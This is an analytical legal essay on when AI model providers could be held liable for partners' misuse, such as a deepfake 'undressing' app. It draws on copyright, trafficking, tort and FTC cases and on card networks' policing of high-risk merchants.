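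The Court contrasted both cases with *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order pharmacy supplied morphine to a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally. He bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine as a typical doctor, who bought about 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy encouraged him with discounts and high-pressure sales, and carried on after law enforcement warned it. The Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction because it had joined in the doctor's business.

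An AI provider could do much the same. Suppose an account manager notices that the photo app sends an unusual number of requests to remove clothing, then offers it a bulk discount and helps its staff avoid false alarms from the nudity filter. The provider would know from the requests what the app was doing, and the discount and engineering help would show that it wanted the business anyway.

The justices in *Cox* disagreed partly over whether this kind of reasoning belongs in copyright. Sotomayor thought it did, noting that the common law treats a person who acts while substantially certain of a result as intending it. But she required specific knowledge, and the notices sent to Cox identified a household's connection without showing who had used it.

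In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), a federal appeal court applied a rule based more directly on notices. Tiffany had sued eBay over counterfeit Tiffany silver jewellery that sellers had listed on the site. Under trademark law, a company can be liable if it keeps supplying someone whom it knows, or has reason to know, to be infringing. The court held that this required knowledge of particular listings, not just general knowledge that counterfeits were being sold on the site. eBay won because it removed the listings that Tiffany reported. If it had left them up, it would have been much more likely to be held liable, even if it had never encouraged anyone to sell a fake.

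### Wilful blindness

A company can be liable even if it deliberately avoids confirming what it suspects. The leading case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), involved a white-label product. A Hong Kong company called Pentalpha bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied almost everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell the lawyer about the copying. Pentalpha sold the fryers to Sunbeam and other American companies, which resold them under their own brands.

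SEB had patented its design in the United States and accused Pentalpha of inducing those companies to infringe. Pentalpha said it hadn't known about the patent. The Supreme Court held that inducement does require knowledge, but that wilful blindness can take its place if the defendant:

1. believed there was a high probability that the fact was true, and
2. took deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

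Pentalpha met both conditions. It copied an overseas version of the fryer, which carried no US patent markings, and it didn't tell the lawyer who ran its patent search about the copying, so the search was of little use.

Carelessness doesn't meet this test. If the provider's abuse inbox is badly run and nobody opens the ten complaints, its staff may never have believed anything about the photo app. It would be different if a manager read two of them, realised what the others probably contained, and told the team to leave them unopened. A victim may need the provider's internal messages to find out which of these happened. The test also raises the question of whether a provider is better off not monitoring its partners at all.

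Wilful blindness satisfies only the knowledge requirement of an aiding-and-abetting claim, so the woman would still have to show substantial help. Mexico's complaint accused the gunmakers of a "see-no-evil" approach to their dealers, but such an approach could not make a failure to supervise count as assistance.

### General awareness

Most large providers know that some customers will abuse their models. They publish policies against sexual deepfakes because they expect people to try to make them. This general knowledge is easy to prove, but it is rarely enough to make a provider liable.

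General awareness of wrongdoing was part of what made the defendant liable in *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 appeals court decision that *Taamneh* used as its framework. Linda Hamilton lived with Bernard Welch, who burgled houses in the evenings. She kept the accounts and typed letters for the sale of stolen goods. When Welch killed a doctor who surprised him during a burglary, the court held Hamilton liable for the death, though she had not known about that burglary or planned for anyone to be hurt. She was generally aware of her role in a criminal business, and violence was a foreseeable result of it.

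However, Hamilton knew the criminal and had helped him for years. A model provider with thousands of partners could be generally aware that some are dishonest without having a similar role in any of their businesses. *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* allow claims covering a whole category of wrongs, but only if the defendant's help was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". A provider might meet that description if it designed a cheap, unfiltered image service for apps that other providers had banned. Selling a general image model to a market that includes a few such apps would not be enough.

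### Constructive knowledge

Under some laws, a company can be liable for another's wrong if a reasonable company would have known of it. For example, section 1595 of title 18 of the US Code lets trafficking victims sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that the defendant "knew or should have known" was engaged in trafficking. The defendant must know that it is receiving a benefit, but it can be liable without knowing about the trafficking if it should have known.

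A federal appeal court applied the section to a software supplier in *G.G. v. Salesforce* (2023). The plaintiff was a girl whom a trafficker had advertised on Backpage, a classified advertising website. Salesforce sold Backpage customer-management software and, according to her complaint, gave it personalised advice that helped it grow. The court allowed the claim to continue, with one judge dissenting. It held that she didn't have to prove Salesforce knew about her in particular, and that it was enough that Salesforce should have known Backpage was engaged in trafficking.

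That ruling is much less favorable to suppliers than *Smith & Wesson*. The court treated tailored, continuing support for an identified business as possible participation in that business, even though ordinary companies use the same kind of software. By the same reasoning, an AI provider that tunes a model for a notorious partner and holds regular planning calls with it could face liability.

A claim under Section 1595 can still be hard to win when the knowledge test is easy to meet, because the section applies only to trafficking and related crimes. Sex trafficking of an adult generally involves using force, fraud or coercion to make someone take part in a commercial sex act. The woman in the photo-app example took part in no sex act, so she would probably lose even if the provider should have known what the app was for. The Tennessee teenagers were minors, so they would not need to prove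 force, fraud or coercion, but they would still have to show that a trafficking law covers the creation of fake images.

Negligence also depends on what the defendant should have known, and it covers a wider range of harm. Because the claim concerns the provider's own carelessness, the woman would not have to prove that the provider meant to help anyone. But she would have to persuade the court that the provider owed her a duty of care, which is difficult when a third party's crime causes the injury. Ten complaints about one app would help her show that the harm was foreseeable, and the provider's ability to cancel a key would show that it could have prevented some of the harm.

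### No knowledge at all

A supplier can be vicariously liable for a customer's copyright infringement without knowing about it, if the supplier could control the infringement and profited directly from it. Cox was not vicariously liable because it didn't profit directly from piracy, since subscribers paid for their connection whether they pirated music or not. The authors suing NVIDIA at first had not adequately alleged either control or direct profit. The judge found that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but that the authors had not alleged it could stop customers from using pirated books. The judge allowed them to amend their claim.

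A provider that hosts its model is more exposed. It can reject a request or cancel a partner's key, which is close to the control the authors couldn't show. It also usually charges for each request, so it earns a little more whenever a user makes an infringing picture. A court might still ask whether infringement attracts customers to the service, as the NVIDIA judge did. The partner's marketing page would help the woman here because it suggests that undressing people is part of what sells the app.

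Strict product liability doesn't depend on the ten complaints either. If a court treats the model as a product and finds it defective, the provider can be liable for the first image as well as the eleventh.

### A known partner and an anonymous public

Suppliers have won most of these Supreme Court cases by pointing to the size and anonymity of their market. Sony sold recorders in shops and never learned what buyers did with them. Twitter had hundreds of millions of users, and the gunmakers Mexico sued were two steps removed from the dealers. But a model provider has a contract with the photo-app company and can find every request sent under the company's key. The ten complaints all concern that one account, so the provider could close it without searching through millions of others.

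After selling a Betamax, Sony could do little about how it was used. A provider that hosts its model, however, responds to the partner's app thousands of times a day and keeps doing so after complaints arrive. This makes it easier to show that the provider helped after it knew of the wrong, as an aiding-and-abetting claim requires.

The provider's best reply comes from Sotomayor's opinion in *Cox*, which discussed regional internet companies that buy connections from Cox and resell them to thousands of people. Cox didn't control such a company, and might receive many notices about it without knowing which of the company's customers had infringed. Sotomayor compared these companies to the distributors in *Smith & Wesson* and thought Cox could not be liable for helping their customers infringe. A model provider could likewise argue that it doesn't control its partners or know which of their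 customers misuse the model.

Whether the comparison works depends on who commits the wrong. If a partner runs an honest photo editor and a few users get past its filters, the partner resembles the regional internet company. The provider learns from the complaints that somebody is misusing the app, but the partner isn't knowingly taking part. The photo app in the example advertises undressing, so the partner itself invites the abuse, and the provider knows exactly who the partner is. A provider can also usually see more than Cox could, because the prompts and pictures pass through its machines.

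The claim is weaker again when a cloud platform resells the model. If the provider sees only the platform's account, it is in a similar position to the gunmakers until someone tells it which app to ask the platform about.

### The photo app under each test

The results below assume that at least one employee read the complaints, unless otherwise noted in the table. They also do not account for Section 230, which the provider would probably raise as a defense to many of these claims.

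| What the victim must prove about the provider | Example of a claim | Likely result on these facts | A fact that could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It intended to promote the wrong | Contributory copyright infringement | Provider wins, because the partner wrote the marketing page | The provider wrote or approved the page, or supplied a setting made for undressing people |
| It knew of the specific wrong and gave substantial help | Aiding and abetting an invasion of privacy | Uncertain, because continued service may not be enough help | The provider gave the app a discount or custom engineering after the complaints |
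| It was wilfully blind | The same claim, without proof of actual knowledge | Not needed if staff read the complaints | Staff suspected what the complaints contained and deliberately left them unopened |
| It was generally aware of abuse | A claim covering many partners' wrongs | Provider wins | The provider built its service around apps like this one |
| It should have known | Negligence | The victim can prove foreseeability but may lose on duty | A court holds that a provider must act on credible complaints about a partner |
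| It should have known | Benefiting from a trafficking venture | Provider probably wins, because there was no commercial sex act | The app was part of an actual trafficking operation |
| Nothing about its knowledge | Vicarious copyright infringement | Uncertain, and dependent on control and profit | The provider could not stop the app, or earned nothing extra from these images |

The outcome starts to change when the claim no longer requires intent to promote the wrong. The marketing page, which in a copyright case mainly proves what the partner wanted, helps prove in an aiding-and-abetting case that the partner was the wrongdoer and that the provider, once it had looked, knew this. After *Cox*, the complaints alone can't establish contributory copyright infringement, but in a tort claim they are the woman's best evidence of the provider's specific knowledge.

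The provider's silence has limited legal effect. It removes the defence that worked for eBay, and under the Twitter ruling it might distinguish the provider from Cox. But under *Smith & Wesson*, most failures to act are not aiding and abetting. The woman's lawyers would therefore look for something the provider did after the complaints, such as renewing the contract or raising the app's usage limit.

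California made the test easier to meet for sexual deepfakes in 2025, when it amended its law to cover people who knowingly facilitate them or recklessly aid and abet them. Recklessness means going ahead despite a known, serious risk, so a victim doesn't have to prove that the provider wanted the images made or deliberately avoided the truth. Ten specific complaints left unanswered would be good evidence of recklessness.

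The outcome could still depend on when a user made the woman's picture. For any claim that requires actual knowledge, the provider must have had that knowledge while it was still helping. If the user made the picture in the first week, before anyone had complained, the ten complaints show only what the provider learned afterwards. If the user made it after the tenth complaint, the provider had received all ten by the time its model answered the request.

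## When have courts and regulators held payment companies responsible for merchants?

Payment companies faced the same problem as AI model providers, long before AI. They sell a general service to businesses they don't run. When one of those businesses harms people, the payment company may be the only one worth suing.

When somebody buys a handbag online with a Visa card, the shop (the merchant) sends the card details and the price to its acquirer, the bank that signed it up to take cards. A payment processor often handles this step and may have recruited the merchant. The acquirer passes the request to Visa, the card network, and Visa passes it to the buyer's own bank, which approves or refuses the sale. The buyer's bank later pays the acquirer through the network, the acquirer pays the merchant, and the companies in between take fees. Visa sets the rules but normally has no contract with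 the merchant.

A provider that sells hosted access directly to a partner is therefore more like an acquirer or processor than like Visa, because it opened the partner's account and can close it. A provider is more like Visa when a cloud platform resells its model.

### Stolen photographs and fake handbags

In *Perfect 10 v. Visa* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued Visa, Mastercard, a bank and two payment processors, mainly for helping websites infringe its copyright. The publisher, Perfect 10, said that websites in several countries were selling stolen copies of its photographs. It had repeatedly sent the payment companies notices naming the sites, but they kept processing the sales.

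The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cleared all the payment companies by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the infringement consisted of copying, altering, displaying and distributing the pictures, and that a website could do all of this without taking card payments. Payments encouraged piracy by making it more profitable, but the majority thought this link was too indirect to make the companies liable. It also held that the companies could not control the infringement, since the pictures would still be online after the payments stopped.

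Judge Alex Kozinski argued in dissent that the payment was an essential step in the infringing sale, because these sites delivered a picture only after the card payment went through. He also thought the networks had real control over the sites, because their rules already barred merchants from illegal business and few sites could stay in business without card payments.

Three years later, in *Gucci v. Frontline* (2010), a federal trial court in New York let a similar claim proceed. After suing an online shop that sold counterfeit Gucci bags, Gucci sued three companies that had helped the shop accept card payments: the broker Durango, the processor Frontline and the bank Woodforest. Durango advertised its services to sellers of "replica" products. Gucci alleged that Frontline and Woodforest had looked into the shop's business and handled its chargebacks, which are payments reversed after a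 customer disputes them. Some of those customers had complained that the bags were fake.

The judge held that Durango could be liable for inducing the infringement, and that Frontline and Woodforest could be liable for continuing to serve a shop when they knew it was selling counterfeits, or deliberately avoided finding out, and had enough control to stop the sales.

Perfect 10 had also sued processors and a bank, so the companies' place in the payment chain doesn't explain the different results. The cases differed in both law and facts. Trademark law forbids the sale of a counterfeit bag, so the payment completes the violation, whereas a website can infringe copyright without selling anything. Durango went looking for counterfeiters, and the other two companies had allegedly examined this shop, but the majority in Perfect 10's case saw no sign that Visa had promoted its network as a tool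 for piracy.

Legally, a hosted image model is closer to the handbag case, since the sexual picture doesn't exist until the model generates it. Whether the facts are also similar depends on what the provider did. A sales team that approached apps because other providers had banned them would look a lot like Durango. But for copyright claims, *Cox* has made Kozinski's position much harder to defend, because knowingly serving an infringer is no longer enough for liability.

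### Visa and Pornhub

The longest test of a card network's responsibility is *Fleites v. MindGeek*. Serena Fleites was 13 when her boyfriend pressured her into making a sexual video and posted it on Pornhub under a title that gave her age. She alleges that it had 400,000 views by the time she found it, that Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, took weeks to remove it, and that users kept reuploading it. In 2021 she sued MindGeek and Visa, which had continued to process MindGeek's payments.

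She made two claims against Visa under federal trafficking law. She brought the beneficiary claim under section 1595, the provision at issue in the Salesforce case. In the conspiracy claim, she alleged that Visa had agreed with MindGeek to profit from trafficking.

In its July 2022 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Visa's Motion to Dismiss*, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California rejected the beneficiary claim because Visa had never dealt with Fleites, her videos or the men who exploited her, but it let the conspiracy claim proceed. The judge inferred an agreement from the allegations that Visa knew MindGeek was making money from child abuse videos and kept it as a merchant anyway. According to Fleites, Visa knew from its own reviews of the sites, campaigners' letters, and PayPal's public decision to drop MindGeek in November 2019.

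The judge also gave weight to Visa's power over MindGeek, describing Visa as "standing at and controlling the valve" while blaming someone else. In December 2020, after the New York Times published an article about child abuse videos on Pornhub, Visa suspended its service, and MindGeek removed more than 10 million videos, over 80 per cent of its content.

Visa warned that the claim would upend the payments industry and that it could not police billions of transactions. The judge replied that Visa only had to stop serving one "immense, well known, and highly visible business". Visa also relied on the Perfect 10 ruling, but the judge said that case was different because trafficking law makes profiting from the abuse a crime in itself. On this view, the payment was part of the wrong, as in the handbag case.

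Within a week, Visa's chief executive at the time said publicly that the company strongly disagreed with the decision (Kelly, 2022, *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity*).

### The claims fail in 2025 and return in 2026

A new judge, Wesley Hsu, dismissed every claim against Visa on 26 September 2025, relying on *Taamneh*, which the US Supreme Court had decided in the meantime. According to Buchalter's *Fleites v. MindGeek S.A.R.L. & Visa Inc* (2025), Hsu accepted that Visa plausibly knew of serious misconduct on MindGeek's sites. But a conspiracy also requires an agreement and an intention to further the unlawful purpose. Fleites had not alleged that Visa tailored its services to the illegal videos, coordinated with MindGeek or built any special technology for it.

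Hsu also held that Visa's leverage over MindGeek did not show that it shared MindGeek's aims. This undercuts much of the 2022 reasoning. The removal of 10 million videos is good evidence that Visa could have acted sooner, but not that it wanted the videos there. Similarly, a model provider's ability to cancel a partner's API key shows that it has power over the partner, but is little evidence of what it intended.

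Hsu allowed Fleites to amend parts of her complaint, and the new version alleged much closer dealings between Visa and MindGeek. According to Riverfront Times' *Visa Must Stay in the Pornhub Lawsuit*, the plaintiffs now say that Visa agreed to help MindGeek make illegal conduct on its sites less visible. They allege that Visa and its banks at times recommended rewording descriptions of illegal material, and lifted payment restrictions despite clear signs of trafficking. One of their lawyers told Payments Dive that Visa had excused MindGeek from its merchant standards "because of the volume of transactions MindGeek generated".

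On 9 July 2026, Judge Hsu let the federal trafficking claim and a claim under California's unfair competition law proceed against Visa. He wrote that Visa had "singled out a particular merchant" and advised it on how to avoid regulatory scrutiny. Daily Journal's *Visa must face trafficking conspiracy claims over Pornhub payments* (2026) also attributes the result to stronger allegations of preferential treatment. Hsu had rejected the case ten months earlier, when the plaintiffs described little more than a routine payment service.

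Hsu permanently dismissed the separate claim of civil conspiracy under California law. The federal statute covers anyone who conspires to benefit from a trafficking venture, while California law requires a plan to commit a particular tort, such as publishing private facts. Hsu explained this distinction in a later ruling on MindGeek's lenders, and it probably also explains why the two conspiracy claims against Visa had different outcomes.

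The new allegations could still fail on the evidence. A network that tells a website to remove the word "teen" from its titles may be enforcing its rules against illegal content or helping the site hide that content. The answer may depend on whether anyone also told MindGeek to take down the videos. Visa's internal messages should help settle this, and the plaintiffs may now be able to obtain them.

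Visa had asked the court to sanction the plaintiffs' lawyers, arguing that their allegations were baseless. Hsu refused on 22 July, but that is not a finding that the allegations are true. Both sides then asked the court to give Visa until 8 September to answer the complaint. As of early December, no appeal by Visa had been reported, and a defendant normally needs permission to appeal at this stage. MindGeek, now called Aylo, also faces other cases. In November a judge gave preliminary approval to a $120 million settlement between the companies behind Pornhub and victims in California and Alabama, according to Law360's *Pornhub Gets Initial Nod For $120M Child Content Class Deal*.

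### MindGeek's lenders

The plaintiffs also sued investment funds that lent MindGeek money, but Hsu dismissed those claims in July 2026. Riverfront Times reports that the plaintiffs vowed to appeal over one group, led by Redwood. Hsu's reasons are clearest in the order dismissing the claims against another lender, Colbeck (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Granting CB Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

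Colbeck arranged loans to MindGeek in 2011 and 2013 at more than 20 per cent interest. The plaintiffs alleged that Colbeck knew about the abuse from its checks before lending and from MindGeek's regular reports. They also alleged that Colbeck's founders, under a consulting agreement, directed MindGeek's expansion and picked companies for it to buy. Colbeck won, even though its alleged involvement was deeper than Visa's alleged advice about wording.

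This is partly because Colbeck's role ended in 2018, before PayPal withdrew and before the New York Times article. The plaintiffs could not identify any report or message from which Colbeck would have learned of the alleged scheme, and the documents from Colbeck's checks described MindGeek's compliance procedures as "best-in-class". The loan contracts also forbade unlawful conduct, which Hsu thought was hard to reconcile with a secret agreement to profit from it. Colbeck earned fixed interest and owned no shares, so it did not directly gain from extra traffic.

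The ruling also depended on how the plaintiffs presented their case. They had earlier said that MindGeek's three owners controlled the company, so Hsu would not let them say that Colbeck did. They also gave no specific facts about how the consulting agreement gave Colbeck control. A better-documented consulting role might have kept Colbeck in the case, so the ruling supports passive investors less than it first appears to.

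An AI provider that charges per request earns more when traffic increases. If the partner's API key still works after the warnings begin, the provider could not say that its involvement ended before them.

### "Knows or consciously avoids knowing"

Regulators can act against payment companies without proving a conspiracy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, often uses the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which covers deceptive phone selling. It has to prove three things about a processor:

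- The seller broke certain parts of the rule, for example by lying about what it was selling.
- The processor gave the seller substantial assistance or support.
- The processor knew about the violation or "consciously avoided" knowing.

When the FTC adopted the rule in 1995, it explained that conscious avoidance means deliberate ignorance. This is close to wilful blindness, so a processor that carelessly overlooks a bad client should not be liable. The assistance requirement is easier to meet than in *Smith & Wesson*, because handling a fraudster's card payments can be enough even if the processor offers every client the same service. In 2017 a federal appeal court upheld an order making one processor jointly responsible for repaying about $1.7 million that a phone scheme had taken from consumers.

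The rule could apply to an AI provider whose voice model makes sales calls for a fraudulent partner. It doesn't cover the photo app, which sells nothing by phone. But the FTC also enforces a general ban on unfair business practices, and the test for unfairness doesn't mention what the company knew. The FTC must show substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

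### Cliq's warning signs

In 2014 the FTC accused the Californian processor Cliq, formerly Cardflex, of ignoring warnings and helping a group of merchants take $26 million in unauthorised payments. Cliq settled in 2015 and accepted a court order requiring it to screen risky clients, monitor their chargebacks, and either close the worst clients' accounts or explain in a written report why it should keep them open.

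In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada (2026) found Cliq and two executives in contempt for breaking that order. One client, Target Fulfillment, sold dietary supplements through shell companies, some of them only weeks old. More than 1 per cent of its payments ended in chargebacks every month from February 2021 to December 2022, which should have triggered an investigation. Target Fulfillment lowered that rate by using prepaid cards to make purchases that nobody would dispute. It admitted this when a Cliq executive confronted it in March 2021, and Cliq then processed another $36 million for it.

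Another supplement seller, Limitless, repeatedly triggered alerts from a Visa monitoring programme. In January 2021, Cliq's bank demanded that Cliq drop Limitless. Cliq begged the bank to reconsider, noting that Limitless and one other client made up 20 per cent of its business. Cliq closed the accounts in May, but by July it was applying to open new ones for shell companies run by the man behind Limitless. At one point, 18.4 per cent of the new accounts' payments ended in chargebacks. Cliq wrote in one of its own reports that a site had the same characteristics as others it had closed for fraud.

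In the Cliq case, the court imposed a $6.5 million sanction, less than the FTC had sought. According to the FTC (2026), Cliq had processed hundreds of millions of dollars for merchants on a Mastercard list of businesses that had lost their accounts. The sanction looks small next to that volume, although a processor keeps only a fee from each payment.

The ruling concerned a court order that Cliq had accepted, which was more detailed than the Telemarketing Sales Rule. A processor without such an order has no equivalent duty to write a report when chargebacks pass 1 per cent. But even without the order, it is hard to imagine Cliq persuading a court that it had merely been careless, because a client had admitted to Cliq that it was manipulating the figures.

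### Nuvei, Paddle and the limits of the duty

The payment processor Nuvei settled an FTC case for $4.85 million in September 2026. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) says the FTC had charged Nuvei under the Telemarketing Sales Rule and the ban on unfair practices. Subscription Insider's *Nuvei to Pay $4.85M to Settle FTC Claims Over Merchant Screening* lists the alleged warning signs: chargeback data, complaints, concerns among Nuvei's staff and alerts from the card networks. The FTC also alleged that Nuvei had sometimes failed to follow its own policies.

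In the same statement, the commissioners said that a processor shouldn't automatically be responsible because a bad merchant got past its checks. They focused on whether the processor knew, should have known or consciously avoided knowing. "Should have known" is broader than the Telemarketing Sales Rule's standard and would cover carelessness. The phrase may reflect the separate charge of unfair practices, but a processor would be unwise to assume that only deliberate ignorance matters.

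A 2025 case against Paddle involved an arrangement closer to white-labelling. The FTC alleged that Paddle processed payments for foreign tech-support schemes that deceived American consumers, many of them older people. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Paddle had opened merchant accounts by claiming to be a "merchant of record" or software "reseller". A merchant of record sells to the customer in its own name, so the bank may see one apparently respectable company instead of the many businesses behind it.

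Paddle paid $5 million, and according to the FTC, the proposed settlement also required it to screen its clients and report on their transactions to the companies that provided its payment services. A reseller of AI models could give a provider similar reports on the apps that share the reseller's single account. The provider might prefer not to ask for these reports, partly because it could then no longer claim that it saw only the reseller.

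### Zelle and the operator's own conduct

Zelle is a network for sending money between bank accounts, and scammers often persuade people to pay them through it. New York's attorney general sued its operator, Early Warning Services, alleging that the company had known about this fraud for years, failed to add available safeguards, monitored participating banks inadequately and still advertised Zelle as safe.

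On 20 July 2026 a New York judge let nearly all of the attorney general's case against Zelle's operator proceed. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the operator argued that it only ran a network and could not be responsible for criminals who used it. The judge held that the attorney general had adequately alleged misconduct by the operator itself in how it designed, ran, monitored and marketed Zelle. The allegations are still unproven.

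The attorney general's claim avoids the problem that defeated Fleites in 2025. It concerns the operator's own promises and safeguards, so the attorney general doesn't have to show that the operator agreed with any scammer. A state could bring a similar case against a model provider that advertised reliable protection against sexual deepfakes while its internal tests showed the model undressing people in 40 of 100 attempts.

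The woman in the photo-app example would find that theory harder to use herself. Zelle's victims were its users and may have trusted its advertising, but she never used the photo app, and the provider addressed its safety claims to partners. An attorney general can sue over a deceptive practice without identifying a victim who relied on it, but any money recovered may go mainly to customers.

### What would count against a model provider

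None of these rulings binds a court in an AI case, and several rest on unproven allegations. The woman's lawyers or a regulator could still use them to decide which facts to look for.

| What the payment company did or allegedly did | Case | Equivalent for the photo app's provider |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised to sellers of counterfeits | *Gucci* | Offers an "uncensored" service to apps that other providers have banned |
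| Excused a large merchant from its usual standards | *Fleites*, 2026 | Waives its ban on nude edits because the app sends so many requests |
| Advised a merchant on avoiding scrutiny | *Fleites*, 2026 | Suggests renaming an "undress" button "outfit editor" and leaves it working |
| Argued with its bank to keep a profitable client | Cliq | Asks its cloud host to ignore abuse reports about the app |
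| Took a client back under other names | Cliq | Gives a new key to a company that it knows has the same owner |
| Failed to follow its own policies | Nuvei | Has a rule to suspend accounts after three credible complaints, but ignores ten |
| Advertised safety despite known fraud | Zelle | Promises effective filters after its own tests show that they fail |

Special treatment probably matters most in a private lawsuit. The ten complaints about the photo app would put its provider in roughly Visa's position in September 2025, when the judge accepted that Visa plausibly knew about the abuse but found no agreement. A single email granting the app an exception could change that. The FTC needs less, because a processor that knows about the fraud and keeps handling the payments may already have violated its rule.

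Model providers have no standard equivalent of the chargeback rate. The closest is perhaps the share of a partner's requests that the provider's filters refuse. If the filters refuse one request in five from the photo app and one in a thousand from similar apps, the provider should review the account. But a high refusal rate can also mean that the filters are working, and a low rate can mean that the partner has learned to get around them. A partner could also copy Target Fulfillment's trick and lower its rate by sending thousands of harmless edits. A provider should therefore track the number of refused requests as well as their share, and have someone read a sample of the requests that the filters allowed.

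## What happened when card networks policed merchants themselves?

For decades, Visa and Mastercard have set rules about what merchants may sell, without waiting for courts to settle the networks' own liability. They enforce these rules through banks, using fines and a shared list of businesses that other banks have dropped. Model providers are only starting to police their partners, so the card networks' record is useful evidence of what this kind of policing can achieve and whom it hurts.

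### How a network's rule reaches a shop

Suppose the photo-app company asks an acquirer for an account that takes Mastercard. Mastercard's rules bind the acquirer directly. The acquirer must check that the merchant is a genuine business and include certain terms in their contract (Mastercard, 2026). If the company later breaks a rule, Mastercard fines the acquirer, whose contract with the company normally lets it recover the fine.

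*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains that the acquirer, the merchant's bank, also risks its own money because it has to cover disputed payments if the merchant disappears. Acquirers therefore charge risky merchants more. An ordinary shop might pay under 2 per cent of each sale, while a high-risk online seller might pay 10 per cent or more. The acquirer also commonly holds back a tenth of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, and the seller can lose all the withheld money if the acquirer discovers a crime.

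Before opening an account, the acquirer normally searches MATCH (Mastercard Alert to Control High-risk Merchants), the list on which some of Cliq's clients appeared. Acquirers add merchants to it for reasons such as fraud, excessive chargebacks or illegal sales. An entry usually stays for five years and names the owners as well as the company, so that the owners can't avoid the listing by registering a new company. An acquirer may still accept a listed merchant, but few want to. According to the payments company PayCompass, even a merchant that processes illegal transactions unknowingly can end up on the list, for instance by running an auction site where somebody sells drugs.

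Mastercard investigates suspected illegal sales through its Business Risk Assessment and Mitigation programme. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. Mastercard receives a report, for example from police, a brand owner or a cardholder, and checks whether the merchant takes its cards.
2. If it finds a violation, it notifies the acquirer, which has two business days to respond if the case came from a government body and normally five if it didn't.
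3. The acquirer sends a plan for fixing the problem, along with the merchant's application, contract, monthly sales and any MATCH search from before it opened the account.
4. Mastercard decides whether anyone broke its rules and how much to fine the acquirer.

A bank that responds late or incompletely can face further fines, which grow until it supplies the information. Mastercard also fines banks that file Brazilian merchants under the code for the wrong type of business. The fine is up to 10,000 reais for a small first violation and rises to as much as 600,000 for a fourth large one within a year. Mastercard may halve the fine if the bank corrects the code within five days.

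Visa similarly requires acquirers to register merchants in businesses such as adult content, gambling and online pharmacies, under its Visa Integrity Risk Program.

### Chargeback limits and the adult-content rules

The networks also watch for merchants whose customers dispute too many payments. Mastercard calculates a merchant's rate by dividing the number of chargebacks in a month by the number of sales in the previous month. It classes a merchant as "excessive" if it has both at least 100 chargebacks and a rate of at least 1.5 per cent, and as "high excessive" at 300 chargebacks and 3 per cent. A shop with 20,000 sales in June and 320 chargebacks in July would have a rate of 1.6 per cent and fall into the first group. Fines start at $1,000 in the second month and can rise to as much as $100,000 a month for the first group and $200,000 for the second. Accounts at Cliq once reached 18.4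 per cent, about six times the 3 per cent threshold.

Visa limits merchants' combined rate of disputes and fraud reports. In April 2026 it lowered the limit from 2.2 per cent to 1.5 per cent in most regions. The limit applies to merchants with at least 1,500 such cases in a month. According to ChargebackHelp's *Mastercard Global Merchant Audit Program Explained*, a new Mastercard programme will keep the existing chargeback tiers and add others. Since July 2026 Mastercard has run a separate programme for suspected scam merchants, which, according to the software company Chargeflow, leads to immediate termination.

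None of these limits would catch the photo app. Its customers get the pictures they paid for and have no reason to dispute the charge, and the woman in the picture has no payment to reverse. The networks depend on complaints, or on rules about particular kinds of merchants, to address harm to people outside the transaction.

Mastercard's rules for adult websites are the best example of such rules. It announced them in April 2021, and they took effect that October. The acquirer must certify that a site has controls, which include:

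- verifying the age and identity of everyone who uploads material or appears in it;
- reviewing material before publication;
- resolving complaints about illegal or non-consensual material within seven business days;
- letting anyone who appears in a picture or video ask for its removal.

These rules give people who aren't customers a right to complain, which would help the woman if the photo app counted as an adult site. However, the app is marketed as a photo editor, so its acquirer may never have registered it as an adult merchant.

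### Three banks behind most of the spam

The best evidence that payment controls can work comes from research on spam email. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied where the spam business was easiest to interrupt. Between August and October 2010, they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam feeds and from computers infected with spam software. They visited the sites and grouped those selling medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software by the organisation behind them.

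Levchenko and colleagues then placed more than 100 orders with prepaid Visa cards from an issuer that let them see the transaction records, which name the bank that received each payment. The 76 purchases with usable records went through only 13 banks. After weighting the results by how much spam advertised each seller, they calculated that three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, served over 95 per cent of the advertised goods.

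Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One Russian company had registered almost 40 per cent of the advertised domain names. But a spammer could buy a new domain for less than a dollar and move to a new server almost at once, while getting a new merchant account took days or weeks. The researchers kept ordering for another four months. Many sellers changed banks in that time, but only one of the banks was new to the study.

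The 95 per cent figure rests on the assumption that every site run by the same seller used the same bank, which the test purchases largely confirmed. The more serious limitation was that nobody had yet tried to close the accounts on a large scale, so Levchenko and colleagues could identify a bottleneck but couldn't show what would happen if someone blocked it.

### What happened when brand owners complained

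That test came a year later, in 2011, when Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods, and brand owners began making test purchases and reporting the sellers to the card networks. McCoy and colleagues, who included several members of the earlier team, followed 25 organisations selling medicines and 15 selling pirated software over two years. They tried to place 676 orders, of which 429 went through, and obtained records of roughly 170 complaints.

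In all but a few cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. The researchers then looked at the next purchase from the same seller and compared accounts that had received complaints with accounts that had become inactive for other reasons.

| What the seller did after an account went quiet | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Used another account at the same bank | 67 (36%) | 5 (10%) |
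| Moved to a different bank | 84 (45%) | 33 (69%) |
| Completed no further sales to the researchers | 34 (18%) | 10 (21%) |

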